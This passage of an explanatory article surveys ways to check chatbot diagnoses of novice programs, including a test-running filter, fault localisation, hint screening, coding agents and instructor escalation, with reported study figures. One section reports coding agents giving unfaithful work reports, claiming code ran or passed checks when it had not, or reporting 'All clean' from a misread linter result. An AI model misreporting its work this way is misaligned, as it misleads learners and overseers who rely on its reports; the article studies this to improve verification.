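The experiment didn't test the rejection of wrong advice either, because the tutor had the correct equation from the start. A course can give a chatbot similar help by supplying a model solution and tests for each exercise, but a learner who pastes her own program into a public chatbot usually can't provide these.

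### Running the proposed fix

Tool makers could also try to train models to handle disputes better, but training a model to resist pressure can make it harder to correct. Checking the model's claims with other software avoids this problem.

Jin and Chen built a filter that steps in when a model rejects a program and proposes a fix. The filter runs both the original and the fixed program on the tests that come with the exercise, and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

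| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the fault report |
| Fails | Fails | Goes back to the exercise's own tests and asks the model again, up to twice; keeps the report if that settles nothing |

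Suppose a chatbot claims that `/` in the learner's corrected program discards the decimal part, and proposes `float(total) / len(scores)` instead. Both versions give the same output on every test, so the filter would throw out the report before she saw it.

These are the results on HumanEval with the full prompt:

| Model | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
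|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 23.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% | 16.5% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% | 27.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% |

With the filter, the false alarm rate fell on average from 54.8% to 16.3%. It fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. In the earlier example of 800 correct programs and 200 faulty ones, the share of GPT-4o's fault reports that are real would rise from about 26% to 51%. Current models raise far fewer false alarms to begin with, so the filter would have less to remove.

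A faulty program that passes every test looks correct, so the filter can turn a justified rejection into a miss. Jin and Chen consider this risk greatest on QuixBugs, which has shallow tests. Misses there rose by 2.5 percentage points for four of the five models, although that is only one program in 40.

A more serious problem with the results is that the filter had something close to an answer key, because a correct program in these collections should pass the collection's own tests. Much of the improvement may come from running those tests, which a teacher could do without asking a model for a verdict. The experiment can't show how well the filter would work for a chatbot user who has no set of tests and must rely on the ones GPT-4o writes.

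The filter also checks whether the program is faulty, but not whether the chatbot has correctly explained why. The program in the original conversation is faulty, so if the chatbot blames a second definition but supplies a rewritten function with `return` in the right place, the original fails and the fix passes. The filter would then keep the report, including its false explanation.

In Jin and Chen's data, when models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations described the symptom correctly in more than 90% of cases but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and collection. These figures probably exaggerate how often the models misidentified the bug, because the bug types are broad and overlap somewhat, and GPT-4o did the scoring. The newer models Farrag tested almost always identified the planted fault.

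A technique from HypoCompass might help when a chatbot reports duplicate code that isn't there. The model HypoCompass used often changed several things at once when asked to fix one bug. HypoCompass reduced these excessive changes by 70% by having the model first copy out the lines that needed editing and then write their replacements. Ordinary software could compare the copied lines with the learner's file. A chatbot that claimed `average` was defined twice would have to copy out both definitions. It would either fail to produce the second or produce one that isn't in the file, and the tool could reject the diagnosis without running any code.

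### Choosing the line and checking the hint

CodeHinter, the tool described in *Designing for Novice Debuggers*, finds suspicious lines without relying on a language model. It runs the student's program on a set of tests. If any fail, the student can ask for fault localisation, which scores each line by how often it runs in failing tests compared with passing ones. The tool then selects up to three of the highest-scoring lines and prompts GPT-4o to explain why they are likely to be wrong, so the model can't choose a line that doesn't exist.

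A chatbot asked to explain highlighted lines can describe a fault that doesn't exist, because the request assumes that something is wrong with them. According to the paper, the method can also highlight the wrong place. If a faulty condition sends the program to the wrong assignment, the method may highlight the assignment instead of the condition.

It would also be of little use with the `average` program. The program passes a test with `[70]` and fails one with `[70, 80]`, but both tests run exactly the same lines, so the scores can't distinguish the `return` line from the others. Ten undergraduates tried CodeHinter and liked this feature best of its four debugging aids. The study measured usability and did not report whether the explanations were right.

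Tool makers can also test a hint on a simulated student. In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 used a failing test and a corrected program to write a one-sentence hint and a longer explanation. The weaker GPT-3.5 then played the student, and the system released the hint only if the explanation seemed to help it repair the code. GPT-3.5 worked better in this role than GPT-4, perhaps because a strong model can often repair a program without any help.

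About 95% of the released hints were good, and the system released one for more than 70% of the programs. For 1,000 faulty programs, that means at least 700 hints, about 35 of them poor, and up to 300 programs with no hint. Withholding some hints is reasonable if it means fewer wrong diagnoses. But every program in the test was faulty, so the test did not show how often the system would report faults in correct programs.

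A hint that satisfies experts may not help the student. In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared student and expert ratings of 139 hints from a Python course. Students found 37 hints unhelpful that experts had rated highly, sometimes because the hint addressed a different problem from the one that worried the student. They liked 11 that experts had rated poorly, most of which were partly incorrect. Tool makers therefore can't rely on a "helpful" button to find wrong diagnoses.

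### When the assistant can run code itself

A coding agent can search files and run programs, so one search of the learner's file is enough to settle whether `average` is defined twice. If she has saved her latest changes, the search also avoids confusion with old copies of the code in the conversation.

The learner still needs to know whether the agent did the search. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested four coding agents, offers some encouraging evidence. Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the project's tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the record could be checked. But those projects already had tests, and the agents were writing code rather than answering a beginner's question.

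Other agents have reported checks that did not happen. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other agents, identified six final reports that the records contradicted. In four of them, the agent claimed that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote that its finished program produced the required reports, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An agent that tells a learner "I tested it" may therefore have tested only an earlier version of the code. Farrag's Codex agent made a similar mistake when it ran its own corrected programs instead of the ones it was judging.

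An agent can also run a check and misread the result. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent filtered a linter's output to one line showing that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but a linter can find errors without fixing them. The paper proposes that agents show the evidence next to each claim, although nobody has tested whether this changes what readers decide.

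For the `average` program, the evidence could be as short as this:

```
Searched average.py for "def average": 1 match, line 1
Ran average.py: printed 23.333333333333332
```

The software that runs the commands should write these lines, because a model can write a convincing result for a command that never ran. The lines should also name the file, so that the learner can see whether the agent ran her program or its own version. A claim about a second definition would then appear directly above the search result that disproves it.

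Better checks won't necessarily help beginners judge a diagnosis for themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices who used coding agents submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Users understood more when the agent wrote simpler code. An agent that fixes the misplaced `return` and reruns the program gives the learner the right output, but she may be no better prepared to spot the next wrong diagnosis.

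### Passing the dispute to a person

If the learner and the chatbot still disagree, a teacher can decide who is right. Phung, Brooks and colleagues (2025) built this option into an online Python course for 82 master's students, described in *Closing the Loop*. Students could ask GPT-4o for a hint, rate it, and send the problem to an instructor if they found the hint unhelpful.

Students rated 146 of 673 hints as unhelpful, but only nine students used the option to ask an instructor, 16 times in all. The wait may have put them off. An instructor's reply took 13.5 hours on average, compared with about 20 seconds for a hint, although the instructor needed only about 18 minutes after opening a request. Students kept working in the meantime, but they solved the problem before the reply arrived in only a quarter of cases.

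Those nine students were fairly good at recognising wrong advice. They passed on 54% of the unhelpful hints that were incorrect, a higher rate than for hints that were merely vague or off the point. This is the most direct evidence from any of these tools that learners can reject a wrong hint, but it comes from a few students who chose to use the system. It also leaves out anyone who believed a wrong hint and rated it helpful.

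The instructor often did no better than the chatbot. Only seven of the 16 replies met all the quality criteria. Of the other nine, some were incorrect and others were uninformative, unclear or about the wrong issue. When the chatbot's hint had been incorrect, six of the seven replies were poor, compared with three of nine in the other cases. One instructor wrote all the replies and one researcher rated them, so these figures are rough.

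Phung and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, since chatbots are more likely to fail on hard problems and students send on the ones they can't solve themselves. Instructors also saw the chatbot's hint next to the student's code, which may have influenced their replies. Phung and colleagues expected instructors to be wary of the hint because they knew the student had found it unhelpful. But their paper also cites a study by Ahmed and colleagues (2025) in which some teaching assistants relied too much on feedback drafted by AI and missed its mistakes. Hiding the hint from the instructor in half the cases would show whether seeing it makes the replies worse.

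The instructor could not continue the conversation or find out whether a reply had helped. A better system would allow follow-up questions and attach the student's current code, the expected result and the actual output to each request. Phung and colleagues also suggest that instructors correct the student's program before writing feedback. An instructor who did this with the `average` program would have to find the misplaced `return`, whatever the chatbot had said about a second definition.
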